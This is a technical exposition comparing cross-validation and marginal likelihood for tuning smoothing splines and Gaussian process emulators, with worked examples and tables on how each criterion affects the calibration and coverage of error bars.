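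There is also an argument for keeping the early terms of the marginal likelihood, which the prepared scores leave out. With 100 points and two coefficients, the data soon outweigh the prior, but a Gaussian process always falls back on its prior far from the data. The early terms score predictions made from a handful of scattered points, which is like valuing a house unlike any past sale. Leave-one-out on densely packed data includes almost no predictions of that kind. So for a system that has to flag unfamiliar inputs, the early terms may be among the more useful ones, even though they are the least informative about average performance, as long as the kernel roughly captures how the function behaves away from the data.

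## Smoothing a noisy curve: the oldest comparison

Statisticians have compared cross-validation with the marginal likelihood since the 1980s on the problem of fitting a smooth curve to noisy points. They usually use the smoothing spline, which has one main hyperparameter, the amount of smoothing, so it is easy to trace how each criterion affects the error bars.

### The spline and its prior

Take n sale prices yᵢ, with floor areas xᵢ rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The cubic smoothing spline is the function f that minimises

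(1/n) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + λ ∫ f″(x)² dx

The first term measures misfit and the second measures roughness, since f″ is the rate at which the slope changes and is zero for a straight line. With λ = 0 the curve passes through every point, and as λ grows it approaches the least-squares straight line. For every λ, the fitted values are weighted sums of the observations, ŷ = A(λ)y. The trace of A, which is the sum of its diagonal entries, gives the effective degrees of freedom, which fall from n to 2 as λ rises.

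The same curve is the posterior mean of a Gaussian process. The prior is a straight line of unknown level and slope, plus a random function whose slope follows Brownian motion (a continuous random walk) with variance b. If the noise has variance σ², the posterior mean is the spline with λ = σ²/(nb), and the fitted values have posterior covariance σ²A(λ) (Wahba, 2016, *Bayesian Confidence Intervals*). Choosing λ therefore means choosing a prior variance. Draws from this prior have a continuous slope but no second derivative anywhere, so they are rougher than most curves people want to estimate. Silverman (1985) used a similar Bayesian formulation to put intervals around curves.

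Both criteria are easier to understand after a change of coordinates. For given x values, any data set can be written as a sum of the same n wave-like shapes in different amounts. Order the shapes from smoothest to most wiggly, and let zⱼ be the amount of shape j in the data. The spline keeps a share wⱼ = 1/(1 + λdⱼ) of zⱼ and removes the remaining share, sⱼ = 1 − wⱼ. Here dⱼ is the roughness of shape j, which is zero for the two straight-line shapes and grows roughly as the fourth power of j for the others.

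### Two scores for one setting

Leave-one-out needs no refitting here either. The error at point i, for a curve fitted without that point, equals the ordinary residual divided by 1 − aᵢᵢ, where aᵢᵢ is the i-th diagonal entry of A. Generalised cross-validation (GCV) replaces each aᵢᵢ by their average. Craven and Wahba introduced it for splines in 1979. *Generalized Cross-Validation as a Method for Choosing a Good Ridge Parameter* (Golub, Heath and Wahba, 1979) applied it to ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large coefficients. *Convergence of generalized cross-validation* (Jahn and Kirilin, 2025) proved a finite-sample error bound for it and tested it by restoring a blurred, noisy photograph.

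The marginal likelihood needs a small adjustment, because the prior on the straight line is infinitely vague. Generalised maximum likelihood (GML) leaves the two straight-line shapes out and uses the others. Statisticians also know it as restricted maximum likelihood, or REML. Under the prior, each remaining zⱼ is Gaussian with mean zero and variance σ²/sⱼ. Maximising the likelihood over σ² and then over λ is the same as minimising the GML score:

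GCV(λ) = mean of sⱼ²zⱼ² ÷ (mean of sⱼ)²

GML(λ) = mean of sⱼzⱼ² ÷ geometric mean of sⱼ

The formulas look like relatives, and Neumaier, in *Solving Ill-Conditioned and Singular Linear Systems*, derives both from a single two-parameter family of scores. The difference is clearer at the minimum, where the slope of each score with respect to λ is zero:

GCV: Σ wⱼsⱼ (sⱼzⱼ²/σ̂² − 1) = 0

GML: Σ wⱼ (sⱼzⱼ²/σ̂² − 1) = 0

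Here σ̂² is each method's own estimate of the noise variance. The ratio sⱼzⱼ²/σ̂² would average 1 if the prior described the data, and both criteria choose the λ at which a weighted average of the ratios is 1. GML weights each ratio by wⱼ, which is close to 1 for every shape the curve keeps. GCV weights it by wⱼsⱼ, which is close to zero for shapes that the curve keeps almost whole or removes almost entirely. GML therefore depends on all the smooth content in the data, while GCV depends mainly on the borderline shapes, where changing λ affects the fit most. Most of the findings below follow from this difference.

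### Error bars that are right on average

In 1983 Wahba proposed the interval f(xᵢ) ± 1.96 σ̂√aᵢᵢ for the true curve at xᵢ, with λ chosen by GCV. It is the Bayesian posterior interval, but she judged it by how often it contained a fixed true curve. The interval performed well in her simulations, and statisticians spent years working out why.

In the five simulated data sets in Wahba's lecture, the intervals contained the true curve at 91, 87, 91, 100 and 100 of the 100 points. The mean, 93.8, is close to 95, but no single run is that close. Errors at neighbouring points are correlated, so the 100 points amount to far fewer than 100 independent tests. Coverage also depends on the noise estimate. Her output lists what appears to be the ratio of estimated to true noise for each run, which is 0.87 to 0.93 in the three runs with low coverage and 1.02 to 1.03 in the two with full coverage.

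A smoothed curve is biased because smoothing flattens peaks and fills in dips. Its average squared error is the average squared bias plus the average sampling variance. The sampling variance averages σ² tr(A²)/n, while the posterior variance averages σ² tr(A)/n. For a cubic spline, the sampling variance is about three-quarters of the posterior variance. If the truth is as rough as a typical draw from the prior, the squared bias equals the remaining quarter on average. If the truth is much smoother and λ has its best value, the squared bias is only an eighth of the sampling variance, so the average squared error is ¾ × 9/8 = 27/32 of the posterior variance. Wahba gives 27/32 and 1 as the limits of the ratio of average squared error to posterior variance. If the errors are roughly Gaussian, a nominal 95% interval then covers between 95% and 97% of points.

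Wahba conjectured this match between average posterior variance and average squared error, and Nychka proved a version of it. The argument requires a λ close to the one that minimises squared error, which GCV is meant to find, but it does not require the prior to be true.

The match holds only on average along the curve. The width σ̂√aᵢᵢ depends on where the observations lie and hardly at all on the shape of the curve, but bias is concentrated at sharp bends. The table is for a smooth true curve fitted with the best λ, with all the squared bias placed in a fraction of the points.

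| Share of points with all the bias | Coverage at those points | Coverage elsewhere | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 98% | 97% |
| 4% | 69% | 98% | 96% |
| 1% | 10% | 98% | 97% |

An operator who checked only average coverage would see nothing wrong in any row, and the error bars are no wider at the badly covered points than elsewhere. The undercoverage matters less if the system predicts the next noisy observation instead of the curve. With 100 observations and 12 degrees of freedom, most of the prediction interval's width comes from noise, and in the last row the interval still covers the next observation 83% of the time at the worst points. Valuing a single house is a prediction of this kind, but the average price of 200-square-metre homes is a point on the curve, so an estimate of it has the full problem.

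### Truths smoother than the prior

Most real curves are smoother than draws from the spline's prior. Wahba (1985), in *A Comparison of GCV and GML for Choosing the Smoothing Parameter*, showed that for such curves GML undersmooths relative to GCV, and GML's mean squared error falls more slowly as data accumulate. The weights above explain why. A very smooth curve has nearly all its content in the smoothest shapes, so their ratios are far above 1. GML gives these ratios full weight, so λ has to fall to bring the average back to 1, while GCV gives them almost no weight. For rough curves, Wahba found that the two criteria behave alike in large samples.

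In her simulations with smooth true curves, results were mixed with 32 observations, but GCV was somewhat better with 64 and clearly better with 128. *On the discrepancy principle and generalised maximum likelihood for regularisation* extends the finding to several measures of error and to indirect measurements, in which the data are noisy values of a transformation of the curve.

Wahba measured squared error, but undersmoothing affects intervals differently. A smaller λ increases aᵢᵢ, which widens the intervals, and reduces the bias. In the limit the bias is negligible, the squared error is three-quarters of the posterior variance, and nominal 95% intervals cover about 98% of points, compared with 97% for the best λ. So for smooth curves GML gives somewhat wider intervals, which still cover more than 95% of points.

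Sniekers and van der Vaart (2015), in *Adaptive Bayesian credible sets in regression with a Gaussian process prior*, set the prior's scale either by the marginal likelihood or by an estimate of squared error closely related to GCV for known noise. They prove that both choices give sets that cover the truth with high probability, provided that the truth meets a regularity condition explained below and the analyst widens the sets by a constant factor. The theorem does not give the required size of the factor.

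The two kinds of set differ in size. With the cubic spline's prior, likelihood-based sets shrink at the best possible rate when the true curve has up to about two derivatives, and risk-based sets do so for up to about four. For a curve with four derivatives, going from 100 to 10,000 observations narrows the sets about 6.3-fold under the likelihood and about 7.7-fold under the risk estimate, ignoring constants. Naslidnyk and colleagues find a similar advantage for cross-validation when the data have no noise.

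### Unlucky samples and false minima

The advantage shifts to likelihood when the prior is right. Stein (1990), in *A Comparison of Generalized Cross Validation and Modified Maximum Likelihood*, analysed data that came from the Gaussian process behind the spline. For the linear spline, which penalises slope instead of curvature, and evenly spaced observations, the GCV estimate of the smoothing parameter had twice the large-sample variance of the likelihood estimate. He conjectured that GCV's disadvantage would be greater for higher-order splines.

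The weights reproduce both results. GCV uses only the borderline shapes, so it discards much of the evidence about λ. A large-sample calculation from the two equations shows that the variance of the estimated λ under GCV is exactly 2 times that under GML for the linear spline and 10/3 times for the cubic one. For a cubic spline with about ten degrees of freedom beyond its straight line, an estimate of λ that is one standard deviation too low makes the error bars about 6% too wide under GML and 11% too wide under GCV, which is a modest difference for a typical sample.

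In rare samples GCV does worse, picking a λ so near zero that the curve runs through nearly every point and fits the noise. *Behavior near zero of the distribution of GCV smoothing parameter estimates* (Wahba and Wang, 1995) bounds the probability that the score has a minimum at λ = 0, and the bound falls exponentially with sample size. That minimum may be only a local one, but a search can still get stuck there. The manual for the statistics package SAS warns that GCV can have several minima and that the one its software returns may not be the lowest.

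Pure noise around a constant shows why GCV is more prone to this than GML. With many evenly spaced observations, going from complete smoothing to none raises the expected GCV score by a factor of about 2.3 and the expected GML score by a factor of about 8.9. Both expected scores are correctly lower for the flat line, but in a small sample chance can reverse a ratio of 2.3 much more easily than one of 8.9. Small changes in the data can also turn the minimum of the GCV score into a local maximum, so the chosen λ may jump when someone corrects a single observation.

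Reiss and Ogden's *Smoothing Parameter Selection for a Class of Semiparametric Linear Models* (2009) gave theoretical reasons for sometimes preferring REML to cross-validation, since REML's optimum tends to be better defined. In 2011, Wood published a reliable method for maximising REML directly in models with many smooth curves and non-Gaussian outcomes. His R package mgcv, which many applied statisticians use, offers both criteria.

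The case for GCV when the true curve is smooth also depends on fixing the order of the spline. Stein (1993), in *Spline Smoothing with an Estimated Order Parameter*, let the data choose the order along with λ, and found some random functions and some fixed ones for which likelihood does better than GCV in large samples. Part of likelihood's disadvantage in Wahba (1985) therefore comes from assuming the wrong smoothness and tuning only the amount of smoothing.

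For a predictor that must flag its own errors, GCV's failure is more serious than GML's. When the true curve is smooth, GML systematically undersmooths a little, which widens the intervals. When GCV collapses to a tiny λ, very few degrees of freedom remain to estimate the noise, so σ̂ becomes unreliable. GML is the safer default with one curve and a few dozen observations. With several hundred, the collapse is very unlikely, and GCV is worth using for its sharper intervals as long as the noise is independent.

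### Correlated noise

GCV assumes that the noise at each point is independent of the noise at neighbouring points. Monthly price indices, temperatures and sensor readings often violate this assumption. The expected leave-one-out error at a point is the noise variance, plus the squared error of the curve, minus twice the covariance between the noise at that point and the prediction made without it. If the noise is independent, this covariance is zero and the most accurate curve has the lowest expected score. Positive correlation between neighbouring points lowers the score of curves that follow the noise.

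Suppose the true curve is flat, and the noise has variance σ² and correlation φ between adjacent observations, φ² between observations two apart, and so on. The expected squared error in predicting a held-out observation is σ² using the flat line and σ²(1.5 − 2φ + φ²/2) using the mean of its two neighbours. With independent noise the second error is 1.5σ², so cross-validation selects the flat line. The two errors are equal at φ ≈ 0.27. At φ = 0.6 the error using the neighbours is only 0.48σ², so cross-validation selects their mean. But as an estimate of the true curve, that mean has an expected squared error of 0.68σ², while the flat line has zero error.

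The error bars are then wrong as well, because a curve that follows the noise leaves small residuals, which make σ̂ too small. Following the shared noise improves predictions if a deployed system only fills gaps between adjacent readings. But if the system reports the underlying trend or predicts a new period, its estimates will be wrong and its error bars too narrow. The remedy is to hold out whole blocks of time instead of single points, or to model the correlation.

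Krivobokova and Kauermann (2007), in *A Note on Penalized Spline Smoothing With Correlated Errors*, found that when the assumed correlation was moderately wrong, criteria based on squared error could badly overfit or underfit, but maximum likelihood did not. The weights may explain why. Noise with φ = 0.6 has up to four times the variance of independent noise in the smoothest shapes, and it raises the variance of all of them by roughly the same amount. A real curve drawn from the spline's prior would have about 256 times as much variance in shape 5 as in shape 20. GML uses the whole range of smooth shapes, so an even rise across them is weak evidence for a curve. GCV uses only the borderline shapes, where the variance is higher than independent noise would produce.

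The protection weakens as φ approaches 1, because the noise begins to look like a smooth random curve. The analyst cannot tell the two apart from the data without knowing something about the noise beforehand.

### Functions that mislead the marginal likelihood

Whether likelihood-based intervals are safe also depends on the function being estimated. In *Frequentist coverage of adaptive nonparametric Bayesian credible sets*, Szabó, van der Vaart and van Zanten (2015) studied a function built from waves with coefficients θ₁, θ₂, θ₃, …. The prior gives θᵢ a variance of i^(−1−2α), and the smoothness α is chosen using the marginal likelihood. They proved that for some functions, the probability that the resulting 95% posterior region contains the true function tends to zero along a sequence of growing sample sizes.

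Those functions have gaps in their coefficients. With a given amount of data, noise swamps the coefficients beyond some number N. If the coefficients just below N are all zero, the function looks very smooth up to N, so the marginal likelihood is highest at a large α. The region then becomes narrow, even though the function still has substantial coefficients beyond the gap.

One of their simulations shows how little the data help with this. The function has coefficients of 8, 2 and −2 at waves 1, 3 and 50, and its other coefficients are too small to matter at these sample sizes. The data are measurements of its running integral with noise of variance 1/n. Wave 50 is a ripple of amplitude 2.8 in the function itself, but at n = 1,000 it adds a signal of 0.4 noise standard deviations to the data. At n = 60,000 the signal is about 3 standard deviations, which is detectable. At some noise levels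 the estimate was far from the truth and the region around it was very narrow.

Changing the criterion would not remove the problem. Szabó and colleagues credit Low with a theorem that no method, Bayesian or otherwise, can in general guarantee coverage over functions of widely varying smoothness and also give regions as small as each function's own smoothness would allow. Any method that narrows its intervals because the data look smooth has to assume that the part of the function that the data don't reveal is smooth too.

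Szabó and colleagues make that assumption explicit as the polished tail condition. For every N beyond some point, the sum of squared coefficients from N onwards must be at most a fixed multiple of the sum from N to, say, 2N. The part of the function that the data cannot yet reveal is therefore not much larger than the part that somewhat more data would reveal. For all such functions, the region, widened by a large enough constant, covers the truth with probability tending to 1. Sniekers and van der Vaart also need a condition of this kind.

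Szabó and colleagues give three reasons to think the bad functions are rare. They form a small set in a topological sense, removing them hardly changes the difficulty of the estimation problem, and a draw from any of the priors satisfies the condition with probability 1. The last reason is convincing only to someone who already believes the prior. An engineer monitoring a machine whose fault shows up as a fast, faint vibration may be estimating a function with a gap.

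Putting a prior on α and averaging over it, instead of fixing α at its best value, does not remove the restriction to polished-tail functions. *Rejoinder to discussions of "Frequentist coverage of adaptive nonparametric Bayesian credible sets"* (2015) reports the same coverage for these functions with either method, and points to a counterexample when the restriction is dropped.

Ignoring the uncertainty in an estimated prior can still matter when the data contain little information about each parameter. Lee and Deb (2026), in *Parametric Mean-Field Empirical Bayes in High-dimensional Linear Regression*, studied regressions with thousands of weakly informed coefficients and a prior fitted by an approximate marginal likelihood. If 10,000 coefficients are roughly independent and each has a posterior standard deviation of about 1, their sum has a standard deviation of about 100. An error of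 0.01 in the estimated prior mean could shift the sum by up to 100, as much as the reported standard deviation. The shift cancels in a difference between two equal-sized groups of coefficients. Lee and Deb prove that intervals from the estimated prior agree with those from the true prior only for combinations whose weights nearly cancel, and they give wider intervals for the rest.

### The squared-exponential kernel

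The failures that Szabó and colleagues describe occur for unusual functions. Hadji and Szabó (2019), in *Can we trust Bayesian uncertainty quantification from Gaussian process priors*, found a failure for ordinary functions with the squared-exponential kernel, which many people use by default. Under this kernel, the prior variance of the i-th coefficient falls exponentially as i increases and the shapes become wigglier, while the coefficients of most functions fall much more slowly, as a power of i. The marginal likelihood then selects a kernel that varies too slowly, and the error bars barely account for the roughness that the curve misses. For every function whose coefficients follow a steady power law, the probability that the 95% region contains the truth tends to zero. Multiplying the region by a constant, or by any factor that grows more slowly than √(log n), does not fix this.

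They tested this on regression data with a noise variance of 0.5, running each setting 100 times. The table gives the share of runs in which a nominal 95% interval for the curve contained its true value.

| Method | n | Coverage at x = 0.25 | Coverage at the curve's peak | Coverage at x = 0.75 | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal likelihood | 100 | 84% | 1% | 98% | 0.40 |
| Marginal likelihood | 1,000 | 57% | 0% | 97% | 0.18 |
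| Intervals widened by log n | 100 | 100% | 96% | 100% | 1.82 |
| Intervals widened by log n | 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.25 |
| Kernel made faster by log n | 100 | 98% | 35% | 99% | 0.75 |
| Kernel made faster by log n | 1,000 | 97% | 50% | 98% | 0.43 |

Coverage at x = 0.25 got worse with more data because the intervals shrank faster than the bias. Hadji and Szabó recommend multiplying the kernel's estimated rate of variation by log n and refitting, as in the last two rows. This restored coverage at ordinary points but made the intervals about twice as wide. At the peak, the intervals still missed the true value in 45% to 65% of runs, depending on the sample size. In a version with yes-or-no outcomes, coverage at the peak fell from 29% with 100 observations to 12% with 500.

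These numbers describe intervals for the curve. A bias of 0.2 makes an interval 0.18 wide unreliable, but the noise in this experiment has a standard deviation of 0.71, so the same bias would lower the coverage of a 95% interval for the next observation only to about 94%. A system that predicts noisy outcomes could use this kernel for years without anyone noticing the fault.

Hadji and Szabó did not test cross-validation, so their result doesn't show that it would do better. Their plots show better intervals from the Matérn kernel, with its settings still chosen by the marginal likelihood. Draws from this kernel have limited smoothness, and the prior variance of its i-th coefficient falls as a power of i. They left it out of the coverage counts because it took too long to compute. For analytic functions, whose coefficients fall exponentially, they prove that the squared-exponential kernel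 gives reliable regions once the analyst widens them by a constant factor.

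## Interpolating a simulator's output when the assumed smoothness is wrong

Engineers who use a Gaussian process in place of a slow simulation call it an emulator. They might use one to design a stripline low-pass filter, an electronic component that lets slow signals through and blocks fast ones. Six numbers describe the filter's geometry, and for each geometry a program solves a differential equation to find how much of a signal gets through at several frequencies. Engineers can run the program on 60 geometries, fit an emulator to the results and use it to predict the output for other geometries. If the emulator's interval for a new geometry lies well inside the specification, they accept the prediction. If it crosses the limit, they run the simulation. Intervals that are too wide lead to unnecessary simulations, while ones that are too narrow let a faulty design through.

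Most simulations of this kind are deterministic, so the noise variance is zero and the emulator passes exactly through every run, with zero-width error bars there. With noisy data, the noise often hides a poor estimate of the curve. Without noise, the whole interval reflects uncertainty about the function between runs, so a kernel with the wrong smoothness affects it directly.

### One average over two sets of predictions

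Suppose the kernel is a²k(x, x′), where k is fixed and only the scale a² has to come from the data. Apart from constants, the log marginal likelihood of n runs is −(n/2) log a² − yᵀK⁻¹y / 2a², where K is the matrix of kernel values at unit scale. Setting its slope to zero gives a² = yᵀK⁻¹y / n. Because a joint density is a product of one-step-ahead densities, this is also an average over the runs:

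a² = average of (yᵢ − mᵢ)² / vᵢ

Here mᵢ is the prediction for run i from the runs before it, and vᵢ is the variance of that prediction at unit scale. The leave-one-out rule for the scale has the same form, but mᵢ and vᵢ come from all the other runs. Both criteria set the scale to the average squared standardised error, and they differ only in which predictions they average. Naslidnyk and colleagues also prove that the likelihood scale is the mean of the leave-p-out scales for p from 1 to n, a counterpart of the identity of Fong and Holmes.

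They compare the two estimates for the Brownian-motion kernel, k(x, x′) = min(x, x′). Under this kernel the function starts at zero, and its change between two inputs is Gaussian, with variance equal to the distance between them. The emulator predicts a straight line between neighbouring runs. In a gap of width h, the predictive variance at the midpoint is h/4 at unit scale. Beyond the last run the prediction stays flat, and the variance grows in proportion to the distance from that run.

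A simulator whose true output is f(x) = x is run at x = 1, 2, …, 10, and its value at zero is known. The prediction of each run from the earlier ones is the previous output, which is wrong by 1 every time. The unit-scale variance of each prediction is also 1, so the likelihood scale is 1. Leave-one-out cross-validation predicts each of the first nine runs as the mean of its two neighbours, counting the known value at zero as a neighbour of the first run, and this is exactly right on a straight line. Only run 10, which has a neighbour on one side, has an error of 1. The ten squared errors average 0.1, so the cross-validation scale is √0.1 ≈ 0.32. Midway between two runs, the prediction is exact, but the 95% half-width is 1.96 × 0.5 × the scale, which is 0.98 with the likelihood scale and 0.31 with the cross-validation scale.

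If the ten outputs instead alternate 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, every step still has size 1, so the likelihood scale is still 1. Each interior run now differs by 1 from the mean of its neighbours, and that prediction has a unit-scale variance of ½, so the squared standardised error is 2. The first run also contributes 2 and the last contributes 1, which makes the cross-validation scale 19/10 = 1.9. With this kernel, the cross-validation scale is therefore 19 times larger for the zigzag than for the straight line. The likelihood scale is the same for both because it depends only on the sizes of the steps, and a steady slope can produce steps as large as those of an erratic function.

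### How well the intervals keep pace with the error

Naslidnyk and colleagues state the general result in terms of a function's smoothness r, which can be any positive number. For r below 1, the function typically changes by about hʳ over a short distance h. For r between 1 and 2, it has a slope, and the slope changes by about hʳ⁻¹. Brownian motion has smoothness ½. As runs are added and the gap h between them shrinks, the error of a straight-line prediction shrinks like hʳ, for r up to 2. The reported standard deviation at a midpoint is a√h/2, so it shrinks at the same rate as the error only if a scales like hʳ⁻¹ᐟ².

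With the likelihood, the interval shrinks like hʳ for r up to 1. For larger r the function has a slope, so the change between neighbouring runs is proportional to h however smooth the function is, and the interval shrinks only like h. Leave-one-out compares each interior run with the mean of its neighbours, which cancels the slope, so the errors at these runs shrink like hʳ for r up to 2. The last run is predicted from one side only, so its error is proportional to h. It is only one of n terms in the average, but it adds roughly h² to the estimated a², while the interior runs add h²ʳ⁻¹, so the last run dominates once r exceeds 3/2.

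The theorem confirms this for random functions with r between 0 and 2. The ratio of the expected squared error to the expected reported variance stays between fixed positive limits for r below 3/2 under cross-validation, and for r below 1 under the likelihood. For smoother functions the ratio falls towards zero, so the intervals become ever wider relative to the error. For fixed functions, the researchers mostly prove only upper limits on the two scales. Their simulations, with 100 random functions of each kind and up to 100,000 runs, matched the predicted rates.

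Because the boundary terms cause the problem, Naslidnyk and colleagues propose interior cross-validation, which leaves the first and last runs out of the average. This extends the range to r = 2. The formulas show how much this can matter for a very smooth function, f(x) = x² on the interval from 0 to 1. The table gives the 95% half-width midway between runs, divided by the true error there.

| Number of runs | Likelihood | Cross-validation | Interior cross-validation |
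|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 24 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 450 | 78 | 5.5 |
| 1,000 | 4,500 | 250 | 5.5 |

All three methods give intervals that are far too wide, and the problem gets worse with more simulation runs for all but interior cross-validation. An operator who reruns the simulation wherever the interval's half-width exceeds a tolerance would keep adding runs that the emulator doesn't need.

Reported uncertainty that keeps pace with the error may still be miscalibrated. Leaving out a run doubles the gap around it, and the true smoothness determines how much this increases the error, while the increase the kernel assumes is fixed. For many equally spaced runs of a random function, the reported standard deviation midway between two runs approaches the following multiple of the true one.

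| True smoothness r | Cross-validation | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 (as assumed) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1.23 | 1.77 |
| 1.2 | 1.62 | grows with the number of runs |

The top row matters most for safety because the function there is rougher than the kernel assumes, and both sets of intervals are too narrow. Nominal 95% intervals cover about 89% of midpoints with the cross-validation scale and 83% with the likelihood scale. Cross-validation is therefore more accurate whether the function is rougher or smoother than the kernel assumes, but it does not fully correct for a kernel that is too smooth.

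The setting has only one input and no noise, and the scale is the only hyperparameter estimated from the data. Naslidnyk and colleagues found a similar pattern in experiments with Matérn kernels, again with one input. The boundary is harder to deal with when there are more inputs. In a cube with five inputs, two-thirds of the volume lies within a tenth of the side length of some face, so leaving out the runs near the boundary could mean leaving out most of them. Because the scale does not affect the ranking of the error bars, an engineer who places new runs where the emulator is least certain would choose the same runs under either criterion.

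### What happens when the errors are decorrelated

Leave-one-out errors are correlated. If one run has an unusually high output, it raises the predictions for both its neighbours, so their errors tend to have the opposite sign from its own. With the Brownian-motion kernel and equal spacing, neighbouring errors have a correlation of −½. Ginsbourger and Schärer (2022), in *Fast calculation of Gaussian Process multiple-fold cross-validation residuals and their covariances*, worked out the correlations for any kernel and showed that correcting the cross-validation scale for them gives exactly the likelihood scale.

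In the straight-line example, nine of the ten leave-one-out errors are zero and the last is 1. If the Brownian-motion kernel at unit scale were right, the last error would have a variance of only 1/10 given that the other nine are zero. With the correction, it therefore contributes 10 to the sum instead of 1, and dividing by the ten runs gives 1, the likelihood scale. For the zigzag, the correction lowers the estimate from 1.9 to 1, because under the kernel the errors are negatively correlated, so they are expected to alternate.

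The correction uses the correlations that the kernel implies, so it helps only as far as the kernel is right. Ginsbourger and Schärer conclude that leave-one-out does better under a wrong kernel because it neglects these correlations. When the kernel is right, leave-one-out is less precise. For the Brownian-motion kernel with equal spacing, the cross-validation estimate of the scale has about 1.5 times the variance of the likelihood estimate. With 70 runs, the typical error in interval width is about 10% with cross-validation and 8.5% with likelihood, a small loss of precision for some protection against a wrong kernel.

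Leave-one-out cross-validation can do much worse with other arrangements of runs. Ginsbourger and Schärer placed 20 runs of a one-dimensional test function in ten pairs, with the two members of each pair at most 0.002 apart on an interval of length 1. Because each run had a near-copy, the leave-one-out errors were almost zero, even though the emulator made large errors between the pairs. When they left out both members of a pair together, the errors became informative again. Like the leave-one-out formula, their formula for leaving out groups needs only the inverse covariance matrix of the full data set, but it saves less computing time as the groups get larger.

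The runs used to fit a deployed emulator are often clustered, because engineers add new ones near a promising design or the limit of a specification. Leave-one-out cross-validation would then select a small scale, making the error bars too narrow in regions with few runs, where a warning is most useful.

### Bachoc's simulations with a wrong kernel

The scale estimates behave similarly with several inputs. In *Cross Validation and Maximum Likelihood estimations of hyper-parameters of Gaussian processes*, Bachoc (2013) generated random functions of five inputs from a known kernel and observed each at 70 points. Bachoc then fitted emulators whose kernel differed from the true one by a controlled amount, estimating only the scale from the data. In one series the true kernel was a Matérn kernel with regularity ν = 1.5, and the assumed regularity ranged from 0.5 to 2.5. Functions with higher regularity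 are smoother. At ν = 0.5 they are as rough as Brownian motion, at ν = 2.5 they have two derivatives, and as ν goes to infinity the Matérn kernel becomes the squared-exponential. Other series changed the length scale or the exponent of a different kernel family.

He judged each estimate by the relative error of its reported variance against the actual expected squared error. With a correct kernel, the likelihood did better. As the kernel moved away from the truth, both estimates became biased, but the bias of the cross-validation scale grew more slowly, and beyond some point cross-validation did better overall. More runs also helped cross-validation relative to the likelihood, because the random error of both estimates shrank while the bias settled at a level that was lower for cross-validation.

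This held when the runs were placed at random or by a Latin hypercube design, a standard way to cover every input's range evenly. On a regular sparse grid of 71 points the result reversed, and the cross-validation scale could be badly biased. Cross-validation measured only the errors from predicting one grid point from the others, and under a wrong kernel these were a poor guide to errors elsewhere. Removing a point from a highly structured design also breaks the structure, so the prediction there may be unusually bad. The grid and the paired runs fail in opposite ways, but both fail because the left-out points are unlike the inputs the emulator will be used on.

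Bachoc then tested two fixed functions, Ishigami with three inputs and a simplified Morris function with ten. For each, he drew 100 designs of 100 runs and estimated a separate length scale for every input. His cross-validation chose the length scales by squared error and then set the scale from the standardised errors. The last two columns of the table convert his calibration measure into the typical factor by which the reported standard deviations were too large or too small, so 1 is perfect.

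| Function | Kernel | Squared error, likelihood | Squared error, cross-validation | Error-bar factor, likelihood | Error-bar factor, cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ishigami | Exponential (ν = ½) | 2.01 | 1.77 | 1.20 | 1.13 |
| Ishigami | Squared-exponential | 1.50 | 1.53 | 1.30 | 1.28 |
| Morris | Exponential (ν = ½) | 2.03 | 1.99 | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Morris | Squared-exponential | 0.86 | 1.21 | 1.48 | 2.18 |
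| Morris | Matérn, ν estimated | 0.75 | 1.06 | 1.38 | 2.04 |

The Ishigami and Morris functions are both smooth, so the exponential kernel is the wrong one. With it, cross-validation gave slightly better error bars than the likelihood. With the more suitable kernels, the two criteria performed similarly on the Ishigami function, but the likelihood gave clearly better accuracy and error bars on the Morris function. Ten length scales are a lot to estimate from 100 runs, and this seems to have affected cross-validation more, since it is the noisier criterion.

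The best-calibrated emulator of the Morris function used the wrong kernel and was tuned by cross-validation. Its typical errors were about 1.6 times as large as those of the Matérn emulator tuned by likelihood. An engineer who flags predictions whose uncertainty exceeds a tolerance could reasonably prefer the better-calibrated emulator when a missed warning would have serious consequences, but would have to rerun more simulations.

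### A benchmark with 48 problems

Bachoc's two functions are too few to show which criterion is better in general, and earlier comparisons on similarly small collections had reached conflicting conclusions. Petit, Bect and colleagues (2021), in *Parameter selection in Gaussian process interpolation*, ran a much larger test on four outputs of the low-pass filter simulation and twelve test problems with one to eight inputs. They fitted emulators to 10, 20 and 50 runs per input variable, which gave 48 combinations, and repeated most of them on 100 different designs. They compared the likelihood with generalised cross-validation and with leave-one-out under three scores (squared error, the log score and a score based on the distance between the predicted distribution and the outcome). They used Matérn kernels with a length scale for each input, and either fixed the regularity ν in advance or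 let the criterion choose it from a list.

The table gives their results for one output of the filter with 60 runs, after they rescaled the outputs to unit variance. Lower interval scores are better.

| Regularity ν | Interval score, likelihood | Interval score, leave-one-out log score | Coverage, likelihood | Coverage, leave-one-out log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1.05 | 0.91 | 99.3% | 92.9% |
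| 3/2 | 0.043 | 0.039 | 99.2% | 92.9% |
| 5/2 | 0.019 | 0.018 | 96.5% | 89.8% |
| 7/2 | 0.021 | 0.022 | 92.7% | 83.8% |
| ∞ | 0.042 | 0.046 | 76.3% | 71.5% |
| Chosen by the criterion | 0.020 | 0.022 | 96.3% | 83.8% |

The choice of kernel matters far more than the choice of criterion. Raising ν from ½ to 5/2 improves the interval score about 50-fold, while switching between the two criteria never changes it by more than about 15%. Petit and colleagues confirmed this across the benchmark by measuring how much each choice contributed to the variation in squared error. On the problems where the errors varied most, the choice of ν typically accounted for more than 80% of the variation, and the choice of criterion for almost none.

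In the top two rows, the kernel is too rough for this smooth output. The likelihood intervals are too wide, covering 99%, and leave-one-out has the better interval score, as the theory of Naslidnyk and colleagues predicts. Petit and colleagues found the same advantage on other smooth problems where the regularity was badly underestimated, but considered it negligible compared with the loss from using such a kernel. When the assumed function was too smooth, the likelihood was the more robust criterion.

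In the bottom row, which is closer to good practice, 16% of the true values fell outside the 95% intervals when everything was tuned by the leave-one-out log score, against 4% with the likelihood. A system that uses these intervals to decide when to rerun the simulation would miss four times as many large errors. The researchers also tried a hybrid, in which the likelihood set the length scales and leave-one-out squared error chose only the regularity. Its 95% intervals covered 93% of the true values, which suggests that most of the loss of coverage comes from tuning the many length scales by leave-one-out, and that using it to pick one value from a short list is fairly safe.

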